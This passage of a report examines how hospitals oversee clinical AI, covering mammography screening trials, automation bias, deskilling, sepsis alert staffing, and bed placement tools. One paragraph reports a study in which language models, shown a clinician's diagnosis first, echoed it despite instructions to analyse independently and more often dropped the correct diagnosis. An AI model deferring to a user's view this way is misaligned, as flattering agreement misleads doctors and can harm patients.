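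A radiologist still decided whether to recall each woman for more tests, but no human approved the sorting that gave some women one reader instead of two.

Sánchez (2026) collects the trial's three sets of results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. The recall and false-positive figures below cover the first 80,033 women, and the others cover the whole trial.

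| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found between screens, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%, or from about two per woman to about 1.1.

The most recent results, on cancers found between screens, address the objection that a programme can find more cancers by picking up slow-growing ones that would never have harmed anyone. If the programme is also catching dangerous cancers earlier, fewer women should develop symptoms before their next appointment. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds,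 or within two years of a woman's last one. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result met their criterion. It is good evidence against a large increase in missed cancers, but it doesn't establish a decrease. The AI group had fewer invasive cancers between screens (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

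The higher sensitivity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the trial could only count a cancer if screening found it or it appeared later. Each extra cancer found at screening therefore raises the sensitivity, even if it was harmless. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers considered separately, which is reassuring. None of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

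MASAI therefore supports dropping the second reader for most women, as long as one radiologist still reads every examination. Lead author Jessie Gommers said the results could justify using AI to free radiologists for other clinical work (AJMC, 2026).

A hospital that copies the arrangement also has to watch for software updates, because they can change who gets a second reader. In records from the Norwegian screening programme, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the cancers that appeared between screens. More than half of the women with these cancers would have had only one reader under the MASAI rule, although a second reader might not have seen anything either.

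### The PRAIM study

The German PRAIM study evaluated software that sorted examinations and also checked radiologists' readings after they made them. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every examination. The software, Vara, labelled the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as normal in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist read one of the most suspicious 1.5% as clear, the software marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. It gave no label or alert for the rest.

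Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the group without AI. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Of the women recalled, 17.9% in the AI group had cancer, compared with 14.9% in the other group.

These figures depend on a statistical correction, because the radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the examinations labelled normal, then switched for the rest to their usual software, which had better zoom and made it easier to discuss findings with colleagues. The researchers had not expected this, and compensated by giving more weight to radiologists who used both kinds of software and by adjusting for the label. After this correction, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

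The correction matters most for recalls, because before it the AI group had the higher recall rate, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls is therefore less certain than it would be in a randomised trial. Some of the authors were also Vara employees.

The alerts show how radiologists respond when their reading differs from the AI's. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their reading in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all cancers in the AI group. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know how many of those women had cancer, but plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

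More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never spread. The rate was 1.4 per 1,000 with AI and 0.8 without. Some of these women may have had treatment they didn't need.

PRAIM also calculates what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal. Radiologists would have done 56.7% fewer readings, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. In the AI group, the programme would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the normal label and avoided 1,905 recalls, about 95 for each cancer missed. The calculation cannot include cancers that the software and both radiologists missed. Every woman in the study had a human reading, so this is much weaker evidence for removing radiologists than MASAI provides for removing the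 second one.

The label may also have made radiologists less watchful. They found cancer in 1.3 per 10,000 examinations labelled normal in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the other group. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and radiologists may have moved doubtful images to the software with better zoom. A programme that adopts such a label should still track this rate.

### Replacing a reader or adding one

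ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, tested AI as an independent reader. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that if the AI score passed a set limit, radiologists discussed the examination even if neither reader had found anything. The researchers could then work out what screening with fewer readers would have found.

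One radiologist plus AI would have found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 0% to 9%. AI as the only initial reader would have found 2% fewer, with an interval from 7% fewer to 4% more. But two radiologists read every image, and they might read differently if they knew no colleague would read the images after them.

Korea's national programme uses one radiologist from the start. In AI-STREAM, a study there, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without, and recalls did not change significantly. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, averages this result with those of MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, but advises readers not to use the average because the three studies were designed to answer different questions. A hospital should instead look for the study whose arrangement is closest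 to its own.

A chatbot can also act as a second reader, but it loses its independence if the doctor gives an opinion first. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published cases to eight language models in 21 configurations. The models shared at least three possible diagnoses with an expert in 65.8% of runs when they worked alone, and in 93.5% when they saw the expert's list first, despite instructions to do their own analysis.

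A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. GPT-4o had the largest drop, at 29.8 points. The conversations were simulated, and newer models have since replaced those tested. Even so, a simple precaution is to ask the model first, save its answer, and only then tell it what the doctor thinks.

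### What happens when the AI is wrong

MASAI and PRAIM measured whole programmes, so they can't show how often a wrong output misled a radiologist. Thomas Dratsch, Xue Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

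| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. Only five radiologists were in that group, so their error rate is imprecise. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers, and a wrong category did not always mean a missed cancer. The experiment shows that a wrong suggestion can sway experts, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how many cancers its own radiologists would miss.

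Training may not solve the problem. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which a language model's wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy. All of them had the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Heat maps and other explanations have not been a reliable remedy either, as the previous section described.

A hospital could reduce the risk by having inexperienced radiologists record their own reading before they see the AI result. This takes longer, but they had the lowest accuracy in the experiment when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and they need the practice.

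### Whether skills fade

Reviewers can catch errors only if they can still do the task themselves. The best-known evidence that this ability may decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Software can help doctors find adenomas by marking suspicious areas on the live video. In a randomised trial of 685 patients cited by Sánchez, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they did not.

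In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres that had begun to use it for some procedures. They compared the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

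The doctors may have come to rely on the software to direct their attention. But the study did not randomly assign anyone, and the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the second period may also have differed from those in the first. Three months is too short to tell whether any loss would last. Sánchez classes the finding as a signal that needs further testing, which seems right.

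A hospital can look for the same decline by doing some procedures or readings without AI and tracking the results. Reliably detecting a fall from 28% to 22% takes about 800 of these procedures in each period. A department can collect that many, but one doctor's figures would mostly reflect chance.

### When staff can't check every flag

On a ward, lack of time can undo more of a tool's benefit than bad judgment. In the earlier invented example, 50 patients are ill and 40 of the tool's 135 flags are right. Suppose the reviewer can check only 90 flags and takes them in arbitrary order. She sees two-thirds of the 40 ill patients, or about 27. If she wrongly dismisses 10% of those, staff act on 24 of the 50, which is 48%. The supplier's figure for sensitivity, 80%, describes only the first step in this calculation:

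$$\text{share of ill patients acted on} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{share of flags checked} \times (1 - \text{share wrongly dismissed})$$

Here that is 0.8 × 0.667 × 0.9 = 0.48.

The hospital can improve on this with the same tool and reviewer. At the higher threshold from the earlier example, the tool raises only 68 flags, of which 30 are right, and she can check them all. Or she can keep the lower threshold and start with the highest scores. The first 68 flags include the same 30 ill patients, and she finds about three of the other 10 with her 22 remaining checks.

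| Way of working | Ill patients she checks | Ill patients staff act on | Share of the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, 90 of 135 flags in arbitrary order | 27 | 24 | 48% |
| Higher threshold, all 68 flags | 30 | 27 | 54% |
| Lower threshold, 90 highest scores | 33 | 30 | 60% |
| Lower threshold, all 135 flags | 40 | 36 | 72% |

Staff treat more of the ill patients at the higher threshold, despite its lower sensitivity, because the reviewer no longer spends time on low scores while people with high scores wait. Sorting by score lets them treat even more, if the scores identify patients whom doctors have not already noticed. The Epic Sepsis Model was poor at identifying such patients at Michigan.

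### Choosing a model to suit the staff

Staffing can also determine which of two models a hospital should choose. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated a sepsis service using records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. In the simulation, one physician assistant covers 200 patients in an eight-hour shift. A patient the tool doesn't flag has a 10% chance of being checked, at the request of other staff, and a flag raises that chance to 60%.

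If the assistant has time for 30 checks and routine requests take 20, there is time for 10 more. Each flag adds half a check on average, so 20 flags would fill that time. Fewer flags would leave some of it unused. With many more, checks on lower-risk patients would take time from higher-risk ones.

If the assistant can make only 20 checks, routine requests already fill the shift. Even then, flagging the patients with the highest scores, about 16 with one model and 9 with the other, worked better in the simulation than flagging nobody, because it made the checks more likely to go to people who had sepsis. Fixed thresholds that ignored staffing found up to 40% fewer treatable cases than the best threshold.

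The two models were the second version of Epic's sepsis model and one that the researchers trained on the hospitals' own records. Epic's model ranked patients better overall, giving an ill patient a higher score than a well one 82.6% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the local model. But when the assistant could make between 10 and 30 checks, the local model led to 13.1% more sepsis cases found on average, and 22.8% more at best. The overall figure gives equal weight to every possible threshold, but a service with few staff uses only a narrow range of them, and the local model caught more ill patients within that range.

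A clinical colleague estimated the percentages for staff behaviour, and no patient's care changed. Chan and colleagues state that they are not recommending their model for clinical use. The simulation does show that the model with the better overall score can be the worse choice for a particular service.

A hospital can compare two models using the scores from its silent run. For each shift, an analyst takes the patients each model scored highest, up to the number that staff can check, and counts how many had untreated sepsis. The hospital should choose the model with the higher total, and repeat the comparison if staffing changes.

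### Mayo Clinic's palliative care tool

Mayo Clinic, a hospital group based in Rochester, Minnesota, designed its review around the number of patients its staff could see. Its tool looks for inpatients who might benefit from palliative care, which relieves symptoms and supports people with serious illness. Wilson, Philpot and colleagues (2021), in *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling*, set out how the first version, called Control Tower, would work:

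1. The software scores all inpatients from 0 to 100 and ranks them.
2. Once each weekday, an operator goes through the ranking and removes patients who don't qualify, such as those due to leave within 24 hours.
3. The operator emails the 12 patients with the greatest need to the palliative care team, with the main factors behind each score.
4. A member of the team assesses each patient and records whether they agree with the tool, with a reason if they don't.
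5. If they agree, the team suggests a referral to the patient's own doctors.

The team chose the number 12 to match its capacity. Ward doctors never see the patients that the operator and the team reject, so they have fewer false alarms to deal with.

*Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral* (2023) reports Mayo's trial of the tool in 12 nursing units, which switched from usual care to the new system in a random order. Patients in the intervention group had palliative care consultations at 1.44 times the rate of those in usual care (interval 1.11 to 1.92). The analysis covered 1,717 of the 2,544 patients assigned to the two groups. The trial tested the software, the operator and the team's approach to doctors as a package, so it can't show how much the operator's filtering contributed.

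Readmissions within 60 days also appeared to fall, but the paper calls that evidence exploratory. Becker's Hospital Review reports a 25% reduction, misreading an odds ratio of 0.75. If 30% of patients in usual care were readmitted, for example, that odds ratio would mean about 24% in the other group, a relative reduction of about 19%.

Healthcare Innovation's *Mayo Clinic, Bayesian Health Develop Solution to Expand Palliative Care Access* reports that Mayo has since developed a new version with the company Bayesian Health. The trial did not test this version. A palliative care team member now monitors the output in real time and adjusts for staffing and the number of patients in the hospital. The tool also prepares a referral order, which the patient's doctor can accept or ignore. Jacob Strand, who chairs palliative care at Mayo, told Becker's that doctors were sceptical of recommendations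 when the palliative team had not first built a relationship with them.

A daily list suits palliative care because most patients can wait until the next morning. Patients with sepsis can't, so a similar filter for sepsis would need someone on duty day and night. Any such filter also leaves some patients unreviewed, such as the one ranked 13th on a busy day. The hospital should keep a record of these patients and check later how many needed help.

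### Tests of whether review is real

A signature on every output doesn't prove that anyone considered it. Four tests can give better evidence.

The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch the AI's errors is to plant some. Airport security services do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. A screening programme can add old mammograms with known cancers and a falsely reassuring AI result to a radiologist's worklist. Staff should know that the hospital does this, but not when. The planted cases must never enter a real patient's record, so for sepsis alerts it is safer to use a training copy of the record system than the live one. Planted errors should be rare, because reviewers who expect one in every batch will be more alert than usual. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 58% and 92%, so the hospital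 should pool results over several months before it draws conclusions.

In a blind second read, another clinician judges the same case without seeing the AI result or the first decision. Cases in which the reviewer overruled the tool are more informative than a random sample. A random sample of 500 mammograms would include only about three cancers, so most of the effort would be wasted. In the ward example, the reviewer dismisses about 66 of the 90 flags she checks, and about 3 of those 66 patients are ill. A colleague could reread all 66, mixed with some accepted flags so that he can't guess the first decision.

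Time per case is the easiest measure to collect. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal, 30 seconds on those without a label, and 99 seconds on those that triggered the check for suspicious findings. This pattern is reasonable, since clear images take less time. A reviewer who spends the same few seconds on every case, or who speeds up sharply towards the end of a shift, is more worrying. A hospital shouldn't set a minimum time as a target, because staff can meet it by leaving the screen open.

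Override rates are easy to misread. Suppose two reviewers each see 100 flags, of which 30 are right, and both dismiss 70.

| | Careful reviewer | Reviewer who guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Flags dismissed | 70 | 70 |
| Ill patients among those dismissed | 3 | 21 |
| Ill patients acted on | 27 | 9 |

Two reviewers can have the same override rate even if one dismisses false alarms and the other dismisses real cases. A hospital can distinguish them only by patients' outcomes, so it should find out what happened to the patients whose flags each reviewer dismissed. This takes days for sepsis but can take two years or more for breast screening. Accepted flags are harder to judge because prompt antibiotics, for example, may prevent the illness that would have confirmed a sepsis flag.

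### Whether human vigilance can be the main safeguard

Some hospital leaders doubt that hospitals can rely on human review as much as they do. Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* reports a panel discussion from April 2026. Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, said that people are "terrible at vigilance" over algorithms and that there aren't enough of them anyway. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care said that a human in the loop is neither feasible nor necessary in every case, because doctors will not check every AI-generated summary and citation. He considers people essential when someone has to act on the output, for instance by giving fluids to a deteriorating patient.

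The experiments support Adusumalli's doubt about vigilance. Most radiologists in Dratsch's study followed wrong suggestions, even though they had far fewer cases to read than in a normal week. Reviewers can also reject good advice. In a trial described by Sánchez, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

The reason to keep human review is that reviewers have caught problems that software missed. Radiologists in PRAIM found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had labelled normal. At least one radiologist read every woman's mammogram in MASAI, so its good results are not evidence for screening without one. Clinicians on a ward can also notice things that the software can't detect, as Adam Hart did when he saw the dialysis catheter.

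The two positions mostly concern different tasks. People are bad at spotting a rare mistake in a long series of mostly correct outputs. They do better when they have their own evidence and form a judgment before seeing the output, as with the PRAIM alerts. A hospital whose main protection is staff watching for rare mistakes is probably less safe than its policy suggests. It would do better to limit flags to the number staff can check, test the tool regularly, and have staff focus on decisions where they have independent evidence.

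The same leaders warned that review is only the first demand on staff. Jefferson Health in Philadelphia used AI to search a year of MRI scans for missed neurological conditions and found more patients than its team could handle. Pfeffer advises working out how many extra appointments a tool will create before switching it on. In the MASAI figures, a recall rate of 2.2% instead of 2.0% means about 200 more appointments for every 100,000 women, and the clinic has to staff them using the radiologist time that the AI saved.

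## Reviewing bed suggestions

A radiologist can check an AI result against the X-ray, but a bed manager has to compare a suggested bed with the other free beds and with the other patients who might need it. Some of the information she needs is on the wards, not on her screen. She can make the comparison quickly only if the tool shows how it reached the suggestion.

### How a placement tool ranks beds

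A typical placement tool applies two kinds of rule. A hard constraint excludes a bed, for example because the patient needs oxygen and the bed has no oxygen supply. A soft constraint leaves the bed available but adds penalty points for a drawback, such as a ward with the wrong specialty. The tool adds up the points for each remaining bed and ranks the lowest total first.

In *Hospital bed planning*, a worked example for the open-source planning program OptaPlanner, hard constraints stop two patients from being given the same bed on the same night. They also enforce age limits for departments, sex limits for rooms and patients' requirements for equipment. The soft constraints include a penalty of 10 points a night for a department with the wrong specialty and 8 for a room larger than the patient wanted.

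Between these two levels, a "medium" constraint makes the program give every patient a bed if possible. Each night that a patient goes without one adds a penalty point, and these points outrank all the soft penalties. When the hospital is full, this rule determines who waits. If one bed is free and two patients need it, one for ten nights and the other for two, the program assigns it to the ten-night patient because that leaves only two nights uncovered, regardless of how ill either patient is. This is a programming example, not a hospital product, but a board should look for the equivalent rule in any tool it buys.

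The program also can't compare every possible plan. One of OptaPlanner's test hospitals has 286 beds and 652 patients over 14 nights, which gives about $10^{1603}$ possible plans. The program searches for a good plan in the time available, so a manager who thinks another plan is better may be right.

### An infectious patient and three beds

In a hypothetical case, a patient in the emergency department has an airborne infection and needs oxygen and a single room. Three beds are free, and all have oxygen.

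| Bed | Where it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Open bay on the respiratory ward | Excluded: not a single room |
| B | Respiratory ward's last single room | Penalty 8, for using the last one |
| C | Single room on a surgical ward | Penalty 15: 10 for the wrong specialty, 5 for a likely later move |

The tool ranks B first. The bed manager has just heard that a nurse on the respiratory ward has gone home ill, and the nurses who remain can't safely take another patient on oxygen. She calls the surgical ward, confirms that its staff can manage both the oxygen and the isolation, and chooses C. This is an override, and the record might look like this:

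| Entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Time and person | 14:20, name of the bed manager on duty |
| Patient's needs | Oxygen and a single room, confirmed by the emergency doctor at 13:50 |
| Tool's output | B first (8), C second (15), A excluded; software version and set of weights |
| Decision | C |
| Reason | Respiratory ward lost a nurse at 13:40 and can't take another patient on oxygen |
| What the tool lacked | Its staffing data still showed a full team |
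| Who agreed | Charge nurse on the surgical ward; respiratory doctor, who will visit daily |
| Other patients affected | One surgical patient, due at 18:00, may need a single room |
| Follow-up | Decide tomorrow morning whether to move her |

The software can fill in the time, the output and the version, so the manager has to type only a few lines. A record designed for screening alerts would leave out the entry on other patients. Without that entry, nobody could later connect a surgical patient's long wait that evening with the decision at 14:20.

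The record also helps the hospital fix the right fault. The tool's data didn't show that the ward was short-staffed, so adding a penalty for short-staffed wards would have made no difference until someone updated the data. With up-to-date data, a penalty of more than 7 points would have reversed the ranking, because B beat C by 7. If twenty overrides in a month have the same recorded reason, the hospital should first find a faster way to get staffing changes into the tool.

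The weights need a similar check. If the hospital had set the penalty for the wrong specialty at 2 instead of 10, C would have scored 7 and come first without an override. The penalty of 10 is a judgment, like the cost of an idle bed in the earlier forecast, and doctors and nurses should have a say in it.

Reviewers should also be able to see the beds the tool excluded. Suppose a negative test result came back an hour ago, but nobody has removed the infection warning from the patient's record. The patient could go into Bed A, which would leave both single rooms free for others. A manager who sees only B and C has no reason to question the warning. A short list of excluded beds, each with the rule that excluded it, would let the manager notice that the warning is out of date.

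### The Kettering prototype

Kettering General Hospital, in the English Midlands, worked on a tool of this kind with the National Health Service's AI Lab and the company Faculty. NHS England's *Improving hospital bed allocation using AI* describes the 14-week project. The team used five years of admission records, with patients' names replaced by codes, and one to two years of patient-flow data to build a virtual hospital for testing ideas. A Bayesian model, which starts from past patterns and gives its predictions as probabilities, forecast how many patients with particular characteristics would arrive.

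The team then compared two ways of choosing a bed. Greedy allocation picks the best bed for the patient at that moment and ignores who may arrive next. Monte Carlo tree search simulates possible arrivals over the next few hours, tries different placements in each simulation and picks the bed with the best average result. The team also considered reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, but ran out of time to develop it.

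At an event covered by the health technology news site HTN (2021), the project team explained greedy allocation using an example hospital with two wards and four beds. A similar invented case shows when the two methods suggest different beds. Two beds are free, one on the medical ward for a patient of either sex and one on the surgical ward for men only. A man with a medical illness arrives, and greedy allocation gives him the medical bed, with no penalty. If a woman with a medical illness arrives an hour later, she can't use the surgical bed and has to wait.

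Tree search might put the man on the surgical ward, at a penalty of 10 points, and keep the medical bed free for a woman who may need it. If the hospital sets the penalty for leaving a patient waiting at 40 points, and the chance that such a woman will arrive is $p$, greedy allocation has an average penalty of $40p$ points. Keeping the bed free is better when $40p$ is more than 10, or $p$ is above 25%. If the forecast puts $p$ too high, tree search could send men to the wrong ward to keep beds free for women who don't arrive.

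The team put greedy allocation into the interface because it needed the least computing power and its suggestions could be explained. The explanations matter more for oversight. A bed manager knows the wards, so she can check a statement that a bed is the best one free now, but she would struggle to check that a worse bed is better on average across a thousand simulated evenings. However, greedy allocation leaves her to think about the next patient, so the forecast should be on the same screen.

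The prototype gave schedulers a ranked list of options and left the final choice to them, according to *Using AI to improve patient bed allocation decisions in hospital* (2023), published by the Accelerated Capability Environment, the Home Office programme that brought in Faculty. It was therefore designed as a human-in-the-loop tool. The page also says the tool makes fewer bed moves and better patient outcomes possible, but tests in a virtual hospital can't establish either.

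A lack of data was the main obstacle. Kettering had no central record of patient flow, and the tool would have needed admission data from every specialty to make its best suggestions, but it covered only selected wards. Staff also needed an easy way to enter changes such as extra beds, a new ward layout or a surge of flu, and the prototype gave them few ways to do this. One member of the bed management staff told the project that people often say "a bed is a bed", but that this is not true.

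No published evidence shows that the tool entered service. NHS England described plans to bid for more money. Later, UKAuthority's *Kettering Hospital to deploy AI for bed scheduling* reported that the hospital was preparing to deploy the system, but that user testing and links to the hospital's other software were still to come. The team released the code publicly, so another hospital can study the method, though it would have to solve the same data problems itself.

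### The Bradford command centre

The best controlled evidence on software for managing patient flow comes from Bradford Royal Infirmary, in northern England. The hospital opened a command centre in November 2019 with GE HealthCare software. The centre's screens update every three minutes and show free capacity, pressure in the emergency department, transfers, discharge tasks and patients who may be deteriorating. GE HealthCare's *Bradford Teaching Hospitals Set to Transform Care with Command Centre* (2019) promised shorter waits and a smoother, faster stay.

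*Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) tested whether patients became safer. The study used an interrupted time series, which compares weekly figures before and after a change and allows for the existing trend. From January 2018 to August 2021, it covered 203,807 emergency admissions at Bradford and 291,018 at nearby Calderdale and Huddersfield hospitals, which had no command centre.

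| Period at Bradford | Deaths per 100 emergency admissions, Bradford | Same period, comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Patient flow programme, from July 2018 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Screens introduced, from May 2019 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Centre active, from December 2019 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Staff engagement resumed, from May 2021 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Deaths fell at both Bradford and the comparison hospitals before the pandemic, then rose by similar amounts when COVID-19 arrived. After adjusting for trends and the pandemic, the study found a fall at both sites in every period, with no significant difference between them. The sizes of these adjusted falls are hard to interpret because the last one at Bradford, 2.5 percentage points, is larger than the hospital's starting death rate of 1.5%.

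When the researchers counted only the screens and the centre's opening as the change, they detected no effect on deaths, readmissions or infections after surgery. They estimated that deaths fell by 0.5 points after the screens arrived, with a confidence interval from a fall of 1.3 to a rise of 0.3. That range is too wide to rule out a useful benefit.

Readmissions within 72 hours fell at Bradford and rose at the comparison hospitals, but this is weak evidence that the command centre helped. Bradford's rate fell from 8.2% to 6.8% before the screens were installed and then hardly changed. The comparison hospitals' rate rose from 2.9% to 5.6% in mid-2019, so suddenly that new recording or admission practices may have caused the increase.

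Results on patient flow were no more encouraging. A companion paper by Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues (2023), *The impact of hospital command centre on patient flow and data quality*, looked at Bradford alone and found no significant change in length of stay. Once the centre was active, emergency patients reached their first assessment about 10 minutes sooner, but the time from treatment to the end of the consultation grew by 53 minutes. The pandemic began three months after the centre became active, so it may explain much of that increase. The records also lacked a treatment date for 43% of emergency visits.

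The project's final report, *Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* (Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues, 2024), disclosed that staff from the comparison site had visited Bradford and copied parts of its command centre. The copying weakens the comparison for later periods, but it can't easily explain the earliest fall in deaths at the comparison hospitals, which came before Bradford had its screens.

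Johnson and colleagues also interviewed or observed 36 staff. Staff felt more in control of the hospital, and credited this more to how they had adapted to the technology than to the technology itself. There was tension between the centre and the wards over who should decide, and confidence in the data varied.

*Evaluating the safety and patient impacts of an artificial intelligence command centre* (McInerney, McCrorie and colleagues, 2022) can't show whether placement suggestions help. The researchers had planned to consider falls, pressure sores, ambulance handovers and transfers within the hospital, but they could not get all the data. None of the outcomes they analysed measures whether patients went to a suitable bed.

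### Claims from hospitals and suppliers

University Health in San Antonio, Texas, reports much larger gains from iQueue for Inpatient Flow, made by the US company LeanTaaS. According to Becker's Hospital Review, University Health's leaders said in a webinar that within nine months the average stay had fallen by more than half a day, discharges had risen by 16% and boarding time had halved. The figures may well be accurate, but they compare one hospital system with its own earlier performance.

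The death rate at Bradford fell by a third between early 2018 and late 2019, but it also fell by about a quarter at the comparison hospitals. Without that comparison, there would have been no reason to doubt a claim that the new screens caused the fall, so Bradford's own figures aren't enough to show that the screens reduced deaths.

Timing can also produce an apparent gain. Suppose a hospital's average boarding time varies between four and eight hours from year to year. Managers are most likely to buy a tool after an eight-hour year, and an ordinary six-hour year would then look like a 25% improvement. University Health also started holding staff meetings earlier, matched staffing to expected demand and united its operational and IT teams, and any of these changes could have shortened stays without a prediction. Becker's gives no figures for deaths or readmissions, which would show whether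 patients left too soon.

Three recent studies don't fill the gap, because none was a controlled test in which a tool changed where patients went or when they left. Garber and Okhrin (2025), in *Machine Learning for Intensive Care Unit Length-of-Stay Prediction*, simulated how predictions would affect the management of intensive care beds, a question they call underexplored. Acosta-Perez, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems*, studied how to predict the number of discharges. *Machine learning–optimized discharge timing in typhoid care*, an analysis of Iranian insurance claims, reports that its model freed 1,801 bed-days, but that number is a projection of what would happen if the patients the model flagged had gone home earlier.

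Older studies mostly measured speed. In *Understanding the impacts of health information systems on patient flow management*, a 2022 review, 25 of the included studies measured length of stay and three measured boarding time. One measured readmissions and one measured deaths.

A hospital can run a better test of its own by showing bed managers the suggestions only in randomly chosen weeks. It can then compare boarding times, moves per patient and readmissions between weeks with and without suggestions. The weeks aren't fully separate, because patients admitted in one often stay into the next, but the seasons and other changes in the hospital would affect both sets about equally.

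### Who approves intensive care moves and discharges

Before a patient moves into or out of intensive care, or is discharged home, someone must make the clinical decision that the patient should move, and choosing the bed is secondary to that. The arrangement below would suit many hospitals.

| Move | Who decides | Who else must agree | What the tool may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into intensive care | Senior intensive care doctor, after talking to the patient's doctor | Nurse in charge, who confirms that a trained nurse is free | Show free beds and everyone waiting |
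| From intensive care to a ward | Senior intensive care doctor | Ward doctor and charge nurse, who confirm that the ward can give the care | List suitable ward beds |
| Home | The patient's own doctor, or a nurse using criteria the doctor has written for that patient | The patient, and whoever will provide care at home | Prompt staff to prepare medicines, transport and paperwork |

The bed manager finds the bed in each case but can't approve the move. If the ward's charge nurse refuses an intensive care patient because nobody on the shift can manage his breathing tube, he stays in intensive care until a named senior doctor decides.

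Hospitals also need a rule about what time of day patients can be moved. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has advised hospitals since 2007 to avoid moving patients from critical care to a general ward between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. A placement tool that runs all night will suggest such moves whenever a ward bed becomes free, unless someone restricts the hours.

Hospitals can improve these moves without AI. *Planning for predictable emergency admissions to improve patient access and flow* describes a trauma and neurosurgery programme that began setting aside "flow beds" in 2012 so that fewer patients had to move overnight. The programme then scheduled transfers out of intensive care for early morning by making space on the ward before it was needed. A hospital considering a placement tool should find out how much it could gain from changes like these alone.

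### When the hospital needs the bed

Pressure for beds can distort the review even when the right people do it. Suppose all 12 intensive care beds are full and a woman with sepsis needs one. A tool ranks the 12 patients by their chance of having to return to intensive care within 48 hours if they move to a ward today. The lowest figure is 12%, and on a quiet day the unit moves nobody above 5%. The ranking puts someone first even when no patient is ready to move, so a tired doctor may wrongly assume that the first patient is ready.

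The doctor may still be right to move him, because the woman could die without the bed. But that is a choice between two patients, and the doctor should record that he was moved early to make room. If the record shows only that he was fit for the ward, ward staff won't know to watch him more closely, and the board won't learn that the unit is too small. Doctors are less likely to confuse the need for a bed with a patient's fitness to move if they decide each morning who is fit before they see the ranking or the number of people waiting.

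Discharge forecasts can turn into targets in a similar way. Staff at University Health used the predictions in daily meetings to track discharge targets, and one leader said that on most days the hospital discharged more patients than the tool had predicted. The forecast may be too low, or staff may be working to beat it. They might do that by ordering medicines earlier, which is good, but they might also send home people who needed another day. The number of discharges doesn't show which is happening, so the hospital also has to track readmissions and deaths after discharge.

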